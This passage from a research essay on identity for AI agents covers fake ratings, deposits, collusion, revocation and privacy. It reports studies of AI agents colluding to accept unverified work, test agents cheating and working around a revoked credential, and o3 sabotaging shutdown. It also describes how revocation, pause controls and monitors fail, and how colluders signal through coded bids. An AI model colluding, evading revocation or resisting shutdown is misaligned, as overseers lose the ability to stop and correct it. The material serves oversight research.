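| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one owner controls the accounts, since strangers can get their first coins from the same exchange, but the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task.

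Ratings also have no fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

The empty registrations are weaker evidence of abuse, because people may reserve names for later and platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. Xiong and colleagues didn't count agents that had cheated and registered again, and a successful restart would look like any other new registration. There was also little to steal, since the median agent on Base, among those whose payments they could trace, had received $0.70.

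Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, and making a score more costly to influence when more money depends on it. They also recommend limiting each principal's influence, however many accounts it has, which requires a way to tell which accounts belong to the same principal.

### Making an identity costly to replace

A registry tied to legal owners forces a cheat to find another company or person to register under. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity, so that an operator can't quietly swap one of them. But sellers have offered code-signing certificates in the names of real companies for a few hundred dollars, a price that won't deter a fraud worth thousands. Legal ownership is a stronger deterrent when the owner has assets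 that a court can reach, because the owner still owes any debts after switching to a new key.

A deposit can deter cheating as much as unpaid work does, at a lower cost to honest agents. In the earlier example, a forfeitable deposit of £59 raises the threshold at which cheating becomes profitable from £10 to £69, the same as ten unpaid periods. If the deposit earns normal interest, entering the market is still worth £100 to an honest newcomer. But the newcomer needs £59 upfront, and somebody has to decide whether the forty pallets were a fraud, a mistake or the work of a hijacker.

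Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee needs no such judge. But to deter as much as ten unpaid periods, the fee would have to be about £65, which would leave an honest newcomer with the same £35. They also show that one fee for everyone can keep out poor participants and still be too small to deter rich ones.

If an agent's identity is tied to a security chip and the registry never lets a chip change identities, starting again requires buying another chip. This stops someone from creating thousands of identities on one computer for free, but a chip is a small expense for a well-funded fraudster.

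The remaining option is to give each person only one identity. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, with an intermediary issuing each person only one per market or community. The intermediary would use a blind signature, which they compare to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper transfers its signature to the pseudonym. The applicant can then prove that the pseudonym is genuine, though the intermediary has never seen it.

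This would make the last row of the earlier table possible, because a market could trust newcomers immediately and exclude cheats permanently. In Friedman and Resnick's game, it restores almost complete cooperation. With agents, one person's identifier would have to cover every copy that person runs, and a fraudster could pay to use other people's identifiers. Permanent exclusion would also be a harsh penalty for an owner whose agent had obeyed a planted instruction. A central authority, which Douceur said was needed, would still have to check that each applicant is a different person.

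The solvent supplier could match its demands to the size of the order, accepting any new key for a £20 sample but requiring a deposit or a legal owner before it ships forty pallets. But if it gives every new key £20 of credit, someone with 1,000 keys can take £20,000, so the supplier also needs to limit the total credit it gives to newcomers.

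## Does identity help agents collude or help overseers catch them?

Deposits, unpaid periods and bans deter cheating only if other parties can recognise the cheater. Sellers who secretly agree to keep prices high also need to recognise cheaters, because each seller is tempted to undercut the rest. An identity that lets honest traders punish a fraudster may therefore also let a cartel punish a member that undercuts the others.

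### What holds a cartel together

Suppose several suppliers let AI agents set their solvent prices, and the agents have settled on overcharging the wholesaler. An agent that keeps its price high earns 3 per round. An agent that undercuts the others takes their sales and earns 5 in that round. With probability *q*, the others recognise it in all later rounds and keep undercutting it, so it earns 1 per round. Otherwise, it goes back to earning 3 per round. Money in the next round is worth 0.6 times money now.

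Keeping the price high forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.6), or 7.5. Undercutting once is worth 5 now, plus later rounds worth 1.5 if the others recognise the agent and 4.5 if they don't:

*5 + 1.5q + 4.5(1 − q) = 9.5 − 3q*

The agent has no reason to undercut if undercutting is worth at most 7.5, so *q*, the probability that the others recognise an undercutter, must be at least two thirds. If they recognise one only half the time, undercutting is worth 8 and the cartel breaks up.

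The calculation applies whether or not the cooperation is harmful. If we replace "keeping the price high" with "delivering the solvent that the customer paid for", honest trade lasts under the same condition. A persistent identity raises *q* in both cases.

The threshold drops quickly as agents put more weight on the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.6, *q* only has to reach one ninth. Agents that trade every few minutes have little reason to discount the next round, so even occasional recognition might keep their cartel going. Identity matters less with only two suppliers, because if one is undercut, the other must have done it.

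### Bidding by name in American spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences in 1994. Companies bid on hundreds of licences at once over many rounds. After each round, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, which helped companies judge what the licences were worth.

It also helped some of them divide up the licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*, filed in November 1998, describes a deal in an auction that had ended the year before. 21st Century Bidding had long held the top bid for a licence in Indianapolis, and Mercury PCS held the top bids in Baton Rouge and Biloxi. Then Mercury bid on Indianapolis:

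| Round | Baton Rouge | Biloxi | Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | | | Mercury, $2,582,000 |
| 121 | | | 21st Century, $2,850,021 |
| 122 | | | Mercury, $3,135,123 |
| 123 | 21st Century, $3,990,204 | 21st Century, $1,650,204 | |
| 124 | Mercury, $4,389,204 | Mercury, $1,815,204 | |
| 125 | | | 21st Century, $3,300,545 |

21st Century ended its bids in 204, the market number for Indianapolis, which let Mercury know what the retaliation was for. Mercury repeated the digits in its replies and never bid on Indianapolis again, although the Department says Mercury would have paid more. The bidders' published names were as useful as the code, because 21st Century had to know which licences Mercury cared about and Mercury had to know who was punishing it.

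In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) looked for such signals throughout the same auction and found that six of the 153 bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In the two blocks open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for the other bidders.

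The evidence is circumstantial, as Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge. They also found that prices weren't appreciably lower on the licences where a winner had used signals to warn off rivals. They suggest that those licences may have been unusually contested, and that the threat of retaliation could hold down prices elsewhere without anyone having to carry it out. This explanation is plausible, since an effective cartel rarely needs to punish anyone, but it makes the damage hard to measure.

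The FCC first replaced typed bids with a short menu of permitted amounts, so bidders could no longer put codes in the last digits. Retaliation continued without the codes. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a case from 2006 in which Cavalier Wireless bid on Hawaii, where T-Mobile had held the top bid for about sixty rounds. T-Mobile immediately retook Hawaii and also bid on Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri, its only bid there in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

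The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that auction, but kept them public because a measure of expected competition was 3.04, just above the FCC's threshold of 3. In the next big auction, for the 700 MHz band in 2008, it published only the top bid for each licence and kept the names secret until the auction ended.

Bajari and Yeo compared retaliation in the two auctions. They counted a bid as retaliatory if a company had just lost the lead on one licence and then bid on another that its rival clearly wanted but that it had shown no interest in itself. On their strictest definition, there were 38 bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate fell even more sharply, from about 2.3 bouts per 1,000 bids to 0.5.

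On Bajari and Yeo's loosest definition, the count fell only from 317 to 275. Many of these bouts may be coincidences, since bidders in 2008 could only guess whom they were retaliating against. The auctions also involved different licences and companies, and bidders in 2008 could choose from at most three amounts instead of nine. Bajari and Yeo therefore don't treat the drop as proof, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

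Anonymity had opponents too. MetroPCS argued that it would hurt small companies, which relied on other bidders' names to reassure lenders about a licence's value. Cramton, writing for AT&T, argued that it would make the auction less efficient.

### Telling an agent that it faces itself

A company that learns a rival's name can look up what the rival did last time. An AI agent that learns a rival agent's identity might also learn that they both run on the same model, and some models cooperate for that reason.

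*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a 20-round game. In each round, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed left the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to favour the common good, told it to favour its own score, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games of each combination.

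What a model was told about the other player's identity changed its contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10, but the direction depended on the instructions. When both players were instructed to favour the common good, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less on average when told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to be selfish, it gave 3.0 points more. Llama 4 didn't follow this pattern.

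Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models in each round who they were playing, and no longer asked for their reasoning. After these changes, no average difference was larger than 1.3 points. In a third study, groups of four real copies played together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, whereas in the first study it had given slightly less. So naming the other player can affect cooperation, but a designer couldn't predict from these results whether it would increase or reduce it. The models are also old by now.

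Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found a more regular effect in newer models. They used a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

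When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave the models similarity scores, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o seemed to choose more or less at random.

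The cooperating models had no future rounds in which to punish anyone, but many reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice they did. In the cartel example, suppose an agent expects its rivals to keep their prices high if it does, but to undercut with probability *b* if it undercuts, leaving everyone with 1. Undercutting is then worth 5 − 4*b*, which is no better than the 3 from a high price once *b* reaches one half, even in the last round. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice doesn't cause its rivals' choices, but agents that act on it could sustain a cartel either way.

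An identity that includes the model's name or a hash of its weights would give agents this kind of signal. The signal may work even without cryptographic proof. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that it was meaningless. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Reassuringly, similarity increased cooperation much less in games with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users or third parties.

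### Collusion that survived a change of partner

If overseers catch two agents colluding, they can withdraw one agent's identity and replace it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether this works in pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work.

The two agents each decided whether a short computer program had a bug. They exchanged a few messages of up to 200 characters, then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, too long to send in those messages, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. But each agent earned 10 points if its verdict on the other's work was right, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work was right. Accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both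 agents accepted.

This is a mild kind of collusion, since the work was usually fine and the agents could accept it only by breaking the rule. It suits the experiment because agents that had never received rewards never colluded, so any collusion after a change must have come from what the agents had learned.

Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved their histories. GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each supplied 15 histories. Each history could then continue several times, with a different change each time. The whole study covered 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of episodes after each change in which both agents accepted:

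| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards continue) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
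| Rewards continue, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Rewards continue, both memories wiped | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Removing the reward did surprisingly little. Replacing one agent after the rewards had stopped seems to have worked, but only because the newcomer rejected the remaining agent's work every time. Despite these rejections, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

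If the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in all 15 runs whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was from a different model.

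Wiping both memories ended the collusion if the rewards had also stopped. When Cahyono removed only one part of the memories (the old messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts), collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and part removed. While the rewards continued, even a complete wipe had no lasting effect on DeepSeek's collusion.

The agents' names mattered very little. In the main runs, the newcomer took over its predecessor's name and nobody announced the change. In a separate test, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that "Bob" was now a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. The remaining agent still accepted 73% of the time, and none of its 146 stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

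So this collusion depended on the agents' memories and incentives. If a registry revoked the identity of one supplier's pricing agent, the supplier could copy the agent's memory to a new identity and carry on. Even if the new agent started with an empty memory, the other suppliers' agents would keep theirs. Overseers would need to save copies of the memories as evidence, then reset every agent involved and change whatever made collusion profitable.

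Hiding the agents' identities from each other wouldn't have prevented this collusion either, because each agent had learned that a summary was good enough and applied that lesson to whichever agent came next. No agent in the experiment was punishing another for cheating. The agents at OpenAI that helped each other cheat on tests didn't need separate identities, since many of them left their notes under one shared credential.

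The most reliable remedy was to let the agents send complete logs, which made the rule possible to follow. The agents then read the logs, and colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 attempts.

These results come mostly from one kind of task, and a price-fixing cartel may behave differently. In database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that the rewards had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25. Cahyono also ran a small pricing game in which three pairs of firms had settled on high prices. Replacing one firm usually ended the arrangement, but the newcomer charged even more, so customers wouldn't have gained.

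### What auditors can do with linked identities

Persistent identities also help auditors, because collusion often shows up only as a pattern across many transactions. Suppose four suppliers compete for the wholesaler's solvent contract every month, and over eight months they win in perfect rotation. If the four were independent and equally likely to win each time, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,700. An auditor can see the rotation only if each supplier keeps the same identifier. If the suppliers used new keys each month, the record would show eight different winners.

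A pattern like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion. An auditor who checked 10,000 such markets would find three or four rotations by chance, and suppliers might also take turns because each can fill only one large order at a time.

Ownership records could expose a simpler trick, in which one company owns all four suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching the network of transactions for circular payments and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. Their registry of legal owners would let an auditor check whether those agents really have different owners. But agents from separate companies can also collude. Tomašev and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages.

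They would also make agents deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer verified that an agent had been malicious or negligent, the agent's stake would go to an insurance pool or the injured party. The stake needed to deter collusion depends on how often auditors catch colluders. In the cartel example, collusion is worth 7.5 to each agent. If ordinary competition pays 1 per round, competing is worth 2.5, so each agent gains 5 by colluding. If auditors catch one cartel in ten, the stake must exceed 50. If linked identities let them catch half, it only has to exceed 10, which honest agents could afford much more easily.

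Auditors also have to know what to look for. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated three workplaces where AI agents had to cooperate: hospitals transferring patients, programmers sharing out tasks, and staff scheduling meetings. The researchers could calculate how well each agent might have done, and so measure whether some had gained at the others' expense. They then gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and had another AI model score the messages for signs of collusion.

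With the private channel, the pair did better relative to the other agents in 11 of the 19 models tested. The score for suspicious messages, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by a full point in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15 of the 19 models.

The first result could plausibly be due to chance. If the private channel had made no difference, each model would have had about an even chance of showing some gain, and 11 or more out of 19 would have done so about a third of the time. The result for the instructed pairs is much harder to attribute to chance, since 15 or more would show a gain about 1% of the time under the same assumption.

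The agents' actions didn't always match their messages. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only messages might accuse these agents and miss others that gained without mentioning a plan. Linked identities would make it easier to match what an agent wrote with what it did.

Nakamura and colleagues started their audits already knowing which agents might be working together. In an open market, auditors would first have to find them, and it would be sensible to start with agents that share an owner or a parent agent. In the hospital simulation, pairs were more successful when they included the agent that controlled shared resources, which suggests that auditors with limited time should watch such agents most closely. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against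 shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

### Identities that only auditors can see

In the 700 MHz auction, companies couldn't see who was bidding against them, but the FCC knew all along and published the names afterwards. A registry could make a similar compromise by giving each supplier's agent a new pseudonym for every tender and keeping a private record of the persistent identity behind it. Auditors could still spot the rotation over eight months, while a supplier's agent would see only that "bidder 7" had undercut it.

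In a market, suppliers shouldn't be able to recognise each other. The wholesaler still needs to know who will deliver its solvent and whether they are reliable, so it could see the names too, as the FCC did. This avoids much of the damage that anonymity would do to honest trade. When agents check each other's work, though, the checker and the agent being checked might collude, so an operator could hide each one's name from the other and assign checkers at random.

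Colluding agents will try to get around the anonymity, because they want their partners to recognise them. An agent could put a code in the last digits of its price, or an agreed phrase in its description of the solvent. The FCC's menu of permitted bids made this kind of signalling much harder, and a tender for agents would need a similar limit, perhaps a form with a few fixed choices for price and delivery date and no free text. Even then, agents might recognise each other by when they bid or which contracts they choose. Patient agents need to recognise an undercutter only one time in nine, so the anonymity would have to be very good.

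Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the details of monitoring secret so that agents can't adapt to it. That makes sense here, because an agent that knows auditors look for perfect rotation can add a few irregular wins.

The registry must also decide when to publish the names, if at all. The FCC could publish them once its auction was over, but the wholesaler holds a new tender every month. If the registry publishes the names after each tender, the cartel can punish an undercutter in the next one. Publishing less often lets an agent undercut several times before the others know whom to punish. In the cartel example, assuming recognition is certain once the names are out, publishing after every second tender would be enough to make undercutting pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the registry would have to publish only after every seventh.

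## Can the identity be used to stop an agent?

An auditor who traces a rigged tender to one agent still has to stop that agent. The auditor can report the agent's persistent identity, and services can refuse requests made under it, but the agent runs on a computer that neither the auditor nor the services control.

### A stop order, step by step

Take the malfunctioning recommendation agent that Chan and colleagues describe, which shows the same ID to every site it disrupts. If its identity can be revoked, stopping it takes five steps:

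1. A service notices the fault, blocks the agent and uses the ID to contact the deployer.
2. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID and investigates.
3. The issuer of the identity, which may be the deployer, revokes it.
4. Other services learn of the revocation and refuse the agent.
5. The deployer halts the program and tells the user.

Without a shared ID, a forum could still try to warn the user. Chan and colleagues expect some users to be careless, or to run too many agents in the background to notice a warning, so they present IDs as a backup. They also admit it is unclear how much harm this kind of disruption would do.

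The first four steps cut off access, and only the fifth ends the computation. After step 4, the agent can still call services that don't check IDs, use other credentials it has found, and send instructions to its sub-agents. It may also find a way around the refusal, as OpenAI's test agents did after losing their package server credential.

### What an agent can do in an hour

Suppose an agent's credential lasts an hour, and services check only its signature and expiry time. If the issuer revokes the agent's identity, the agent can't renew the credential but keeps its access until the credential expires. That takes almost an hour if the agent has just renewed, and half an hour on average if the revocation comes at a random moment.

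An agent that makes one request every two seconds could then do the following:

| Credential lifetime | Average requests after revocation | Most requests after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21,600 | 43,200 |
| 1 hour | 900 | 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 75 | 150 |

When an agent has many copies, at least one is likely to have just renewed its credential and will keep its access for nearly the maximum time. If 1,000 copies renewed their hour-long credentials at random moments, the average copy would have half an hour left at any given time, but at least one would almost certainly have more than 59 minutes.

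The agent also acts before revocation. If services take ten minutes to report the fault and the deployer takes twenty to investigate, the agent makes 900 requests in that time. The average total is 1,800 requests with hour-long credentials and 975 with five-minute ones. Even a perfect live check, in which services check every request with the issuer, would not prevent the first 900.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours live checks in most cases, although they add a network trip to each transaction. For fast agents, South prefers tokens that expire after a set number of requests rather than a set time. At one request every two seconds, a twenty-request token would last forty seconds. A healthy agent would also have to renew its token that often, which comes close to a live check.

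Automatic detection can shorten the first two steps. In *Optional Traps* (2026), AI agents attacked a test system that offered them a fake credential as bait. Three agents used the bait 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served it, and the system revoked each one on first use. It refused their 58 later requests, while other agents, which had separate signed identities, kept their access. But in another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key tried the bait and lost its access too.

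### When a revocation doesn't arrive

The table assumes that services act on a revocation as soon as they are supposed to. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when the message gets lost near the end of its journey. They divide that journey into six stages:

- The issuer records the revocation.
- The issuer's system queues a message about it.
- A receiving server acknowledges the message.
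- That server stores it.
- Every gateway, the software that lets agents' requests through to tools, starts refusing the agent.
- None of the agent's later requests takes effect.

The test system had eight gateways and two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers cut the connection between the second server and its gateways. Both servers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked complete to the sender. The four connected gateways refused all 113 requests sent through them, but the four disconnected gateways let through all 112 of theirs, and those requests created files and database records. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and again on a second set of machines.

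The failure rate of almost 50% comes from how Liu and colleagues divided the requests, so it doesn't indicate how often real revocations fail, but it does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. The researchers also tested the fault on a live agent that could choose its next action after each result. The agent made 344 more successful calls, and the researchers recorded 145 changes to files or databases. Once the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls.

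*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch". Withdrawing an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from that authority, including those of sub-agents, and the revocation document would settle the legal status of anything the agent tried afterwards. The wholesaler could use this to determine who pays for an order that still got through a cut-off gateway, but it wouldn't stop the order.

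### Halting the program

A deployer that answers its messages may still have trouble with step 5. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. None of the six reliably prevented further actions in the way its controls suggested.

In five of them, pausing one action for human approval didn't pause another that the agent had started at the same time. The wholesaler's buyer might be deciding whether to approve a payment while the agent was emailing the supplier to confirm the order. Some frameworks also reported that a run had been cancelled but still let a tool finish its work.

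With live models in control, an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model planned the two actions in parallel. On more realistic retail tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem may be rare in ordinary use, but Khan could trigger it with planted instructions. A separate gate that checked every action before it took effect prevented all the failures and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if the agent can't bypass it.

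Work that has already left the deployer's computer is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. A worker process on another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation. Similarly, the wholesaler could shut down its purchasing agent, and the robot could still carry out a queued command to stack pallets by the fire exit.

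Zhu and Wang propose that each service set up its own barrier against the old authority, then account for every message still in transit. The system would report that the authority had ended, that it hadn't, or that the outcome was unknown, and it would never treat silence as success. In a small test without real outside providers, a late action was accepted in three runs without the barrier and refused in four runs with it. Their guarantee doesn't cover a robot that is already moving.

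Tomašev and colleagues list the ability to interrupt agents as a requirement separate from identity. Overseers would need to track every process an agent had started or delegated, and to restart the agent safely if stopping it was a mistake.

### Stopping 1,000 copies because of one

Suppose the wholesaler's 1,000 instances share one identity, and a supplier reports that one of them is faulty. Each instance does £10 of useful work an hour, and checking the report takes four hours. Revoking the identity during the check would stop all 1,000 instances and cost £40,000. If the faulty instance would do £20,000 of damage in that time, the wholesaler would lose money by revoking the identity, even if the report were certainly true.

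If each instance has its own identity, stopping the suspect costs only £40, which is worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. An operator with a shared identity therefore has a reason to wait for proof, especially when suppliers would bear most of the damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's similar concern that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause large economic losses.

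Stopping every instance can be right when the fault is in the model or the shared instructions, because other instances may be about to do the same thing. Ten faulty instances would do £200,000 of damage, which justifies the £40,000 cost of stopping them all. The wholesaler therefore needs to be able to revoke either one instance or the whole group.

An instance may also work for more than one principal. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in a chain of delegation, so that an agent with valid authority from another source stays active. Zhu and Wang add that such an agent must formally switch to the other authority. Otherwise, it could use the valid permission to continue the cancelled work.

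### An agent that holds its own key

All these methods work only if somebody other than the agent can revoke its identity. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, uses a test version of the Solana blockchain to build an agent whose identity nobody can revoke.

The agent is a very small neural network. A standard function stretches the agent's secret key into a long string of numbers, which become the network's 416 weights, so the same key always produces the same network. When the agent registers, the blockchain stores its public key and a hash of its weights. At every later step, the agent's software must submit a signature and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that a network matching the hash produced the step. If anyone substitutes a different network, the blockchain rejects the step.

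Suzuki's interest comes from artificial life research, which asks what makes something an individual rather than a collection of parts. A physical body resists outside interference because nobody can rewrite matter at will. Suzuki wants a cryptographic counterpart, in which a hard-to-forge key ties an agent to its weights and history. This would also help oversight, because an operator couldn't keep the agent's name and record while quietly swapping the model, as the wholesaler could with its purchasing agent.

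But the overseer loses a good deal:

- **Revocation.** No issuer exists to revoke the identity. Other organisations can attach credentials to the agent, but Suzuki points out that revoking them leaves it intact.
- **Correction.** Nobody can retrain the network without breaking its link to the key. An extension allows the weights to change, but only to others derived from the same key.
- **Changing the rules.** On 2 August 2026, the power to update the agent's blockchain programs was permanently removed, so even their developer can't add an off switch there.
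- **Recovery.** A thief who copies the key has full control, and the rightful owner can't move the identity to a new key.

The present agent is easy to stop. A single operator runs the software that produces the proofs, and can switch it off or stop paying the transaction fees. The agent also halts when its own account runs out of money, although a stranger could add more. It poses little danger because its weights are random and untrained. The longest run described lasted 2.36 days.

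Suzuki suggests dividing the key among several computers so that no single operator could halt or seize the agent. Another suggestion is to let a committee vote to pause it. Neither exists yet, and dividing the key without giving a committee that power would remove the most dependable way to stop the agent.

| Who controls the key | Who can cut off access | Who can end the computation | Main weakness |
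|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | It may be slow, unreachable or unwilling |
| A registry | The registry, even if the deployer objects | The deployer | A mistake or outage can stop healthy agents |
| The agent | Each service, separately | Whoever runs the computer | Nobody can revoke the key or recover it after a theft |

A registry that signed every request could stop an agent between requests, but it could also sign orders the agent never placed. It would be safer to leave the key with the deployer and give the registry a separate power to revoke the identity. South would also have the registry delete the identity and its permissions everywhere after a serious compromise, since an agent that has lost only its current credentials may still have a registration it can use to return.

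### When the identity has something to lose

An identity with contracts, deposits and a good reputation is costly to abandon. In the earlier example, an established agent was worth £100 and a newcomer facing ten unpaid periods was worth £35. Revoking the established identity would therefore cost its owner £65, even if the owner restarted the same software under a new name a minute later. The owner might well dispute or delay the revocation.

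Arbel and colleagues argue that assets give the law more control over AI systems, because a court can take away the money that an agent needs to keep running. They also distinguish between ending an instance and dissolving the A-corp, the AI-run company the instance works for. If one instance shuts down, the company keeps its property and contracts, so an instance that cares mainly about the company has less reason to resist. By the same logic, it has more reason to resist attempts to dissolve the company. Arbel and colleagues accept that instances might also care about their own survival.

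An agent could also use money to escape, by renting computers from another provider after its deployer cuts it off. Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy of the model's weights can do nothing without resources, and compare it to DNA in a test tube. That is reassuring only if somebody freezes the agent's account in time. If the agent's payment credential lasts an hour, it will have half an hour left on average when the agent is cut off, and the agent could spend a lot in that time.

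The claim that a valuable identity would make an agent more likely to resist shutdown rests almost entirely on argument. The main evidence Arbel and colleagues cite on resistance is Palisade Research's experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". The researchers varied what they told the models, but didn't give them contracts or a reputation to lose. So the experiment shows that a 2025 model could resist shutdown, but not that a valuable identity would make resistance more likely.

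The wholesaler can avoid much of the problem by holding its contracts and deposits in its own name. Its staff could then revoke the purchasing agent's identity on Friday and introduce a replacement on Monday, and the suppliers would still be dealing with the same customer.

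## What does it cost users' privacy, and who gains control?

The wholesaler benefits when suppliers recognise its purchasing agent as belonging to the same customer. People whose agents book their flights and order their medicine may not want those agents to be recognised. An identity that lets a regulator follow an agent from one service to another can also let advertisers, employers and thieves follow it.

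### Three services and one job interview

Suppose Maya asks her agent to arrange a trip to a job interview without her employer finding out. The agent uses three services and shows each of them the same identifier:

| Service | What the agent asks for | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A day return to Edinburgh on Tuesday for under £120 | Somebody wants a cheap day trip |
| Pharmacy | A cooling case for insulin, delivered to Maya's home by Monday | Maya, or someone close to her, probably has diabetes |
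| Recruitment site | An interview in Edinburgh on Tuesday, with no calls to her current employer, which it names | Somebody at that company wants to leave |

Only the pharmacy has Maya's name. But a data broker or hacker with all three records could match the identifiers and learn that Maya probably has diabetes, is short of money and will be at an interview on Tuesday.

Flanagan worries about this kind of linkage because agents' requests can reveal what people are trying to achieve and under what constraints. A list of the airline websites Maya visited would reveal much less. Ramil and colleagues define an agent's total identity as the union of its partial identities in every domain where it operates. Each of Maya's three services holds one part, and the shared identifier makes the parts easy to combine.

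The risk grows with the number of services an agent uses. Suppose an agent uses 20 services, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking the user's name along with the agent's identifier. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the services share an identifier, one leak links the user's name to the records at all 20, so the expected number of services with named records is about 13. Using a separate identifier for each service reduces that number to one, because each leak exposes only the records at the service where it happens.

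An ID can compromise a user's privacy even if it doesn't contain a name. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details in an incident report could help outsiders work out who the user is, and that hackers or governments could obtain a deployer's list of which user has which ID. Advertisers could track a long-lived agent, much as they use cookies to track people across websites, and try to get it to recommend their products. Political groups could try to use the agent to influence its user's vote.

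Identity checks can themselves reveal information. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a system that checks an agent's current state as well as its key. It acknowledges that repeated checks could expose patterns in the agent's behavior, a problem it leaves to future work.

### A different name for each service

Maya's agent could use a different pseudonym for each service. Its software would keep one secret, *k*, and combine it with the service's name in a keyed hash function:

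*pseudonym = H(k, service name)*

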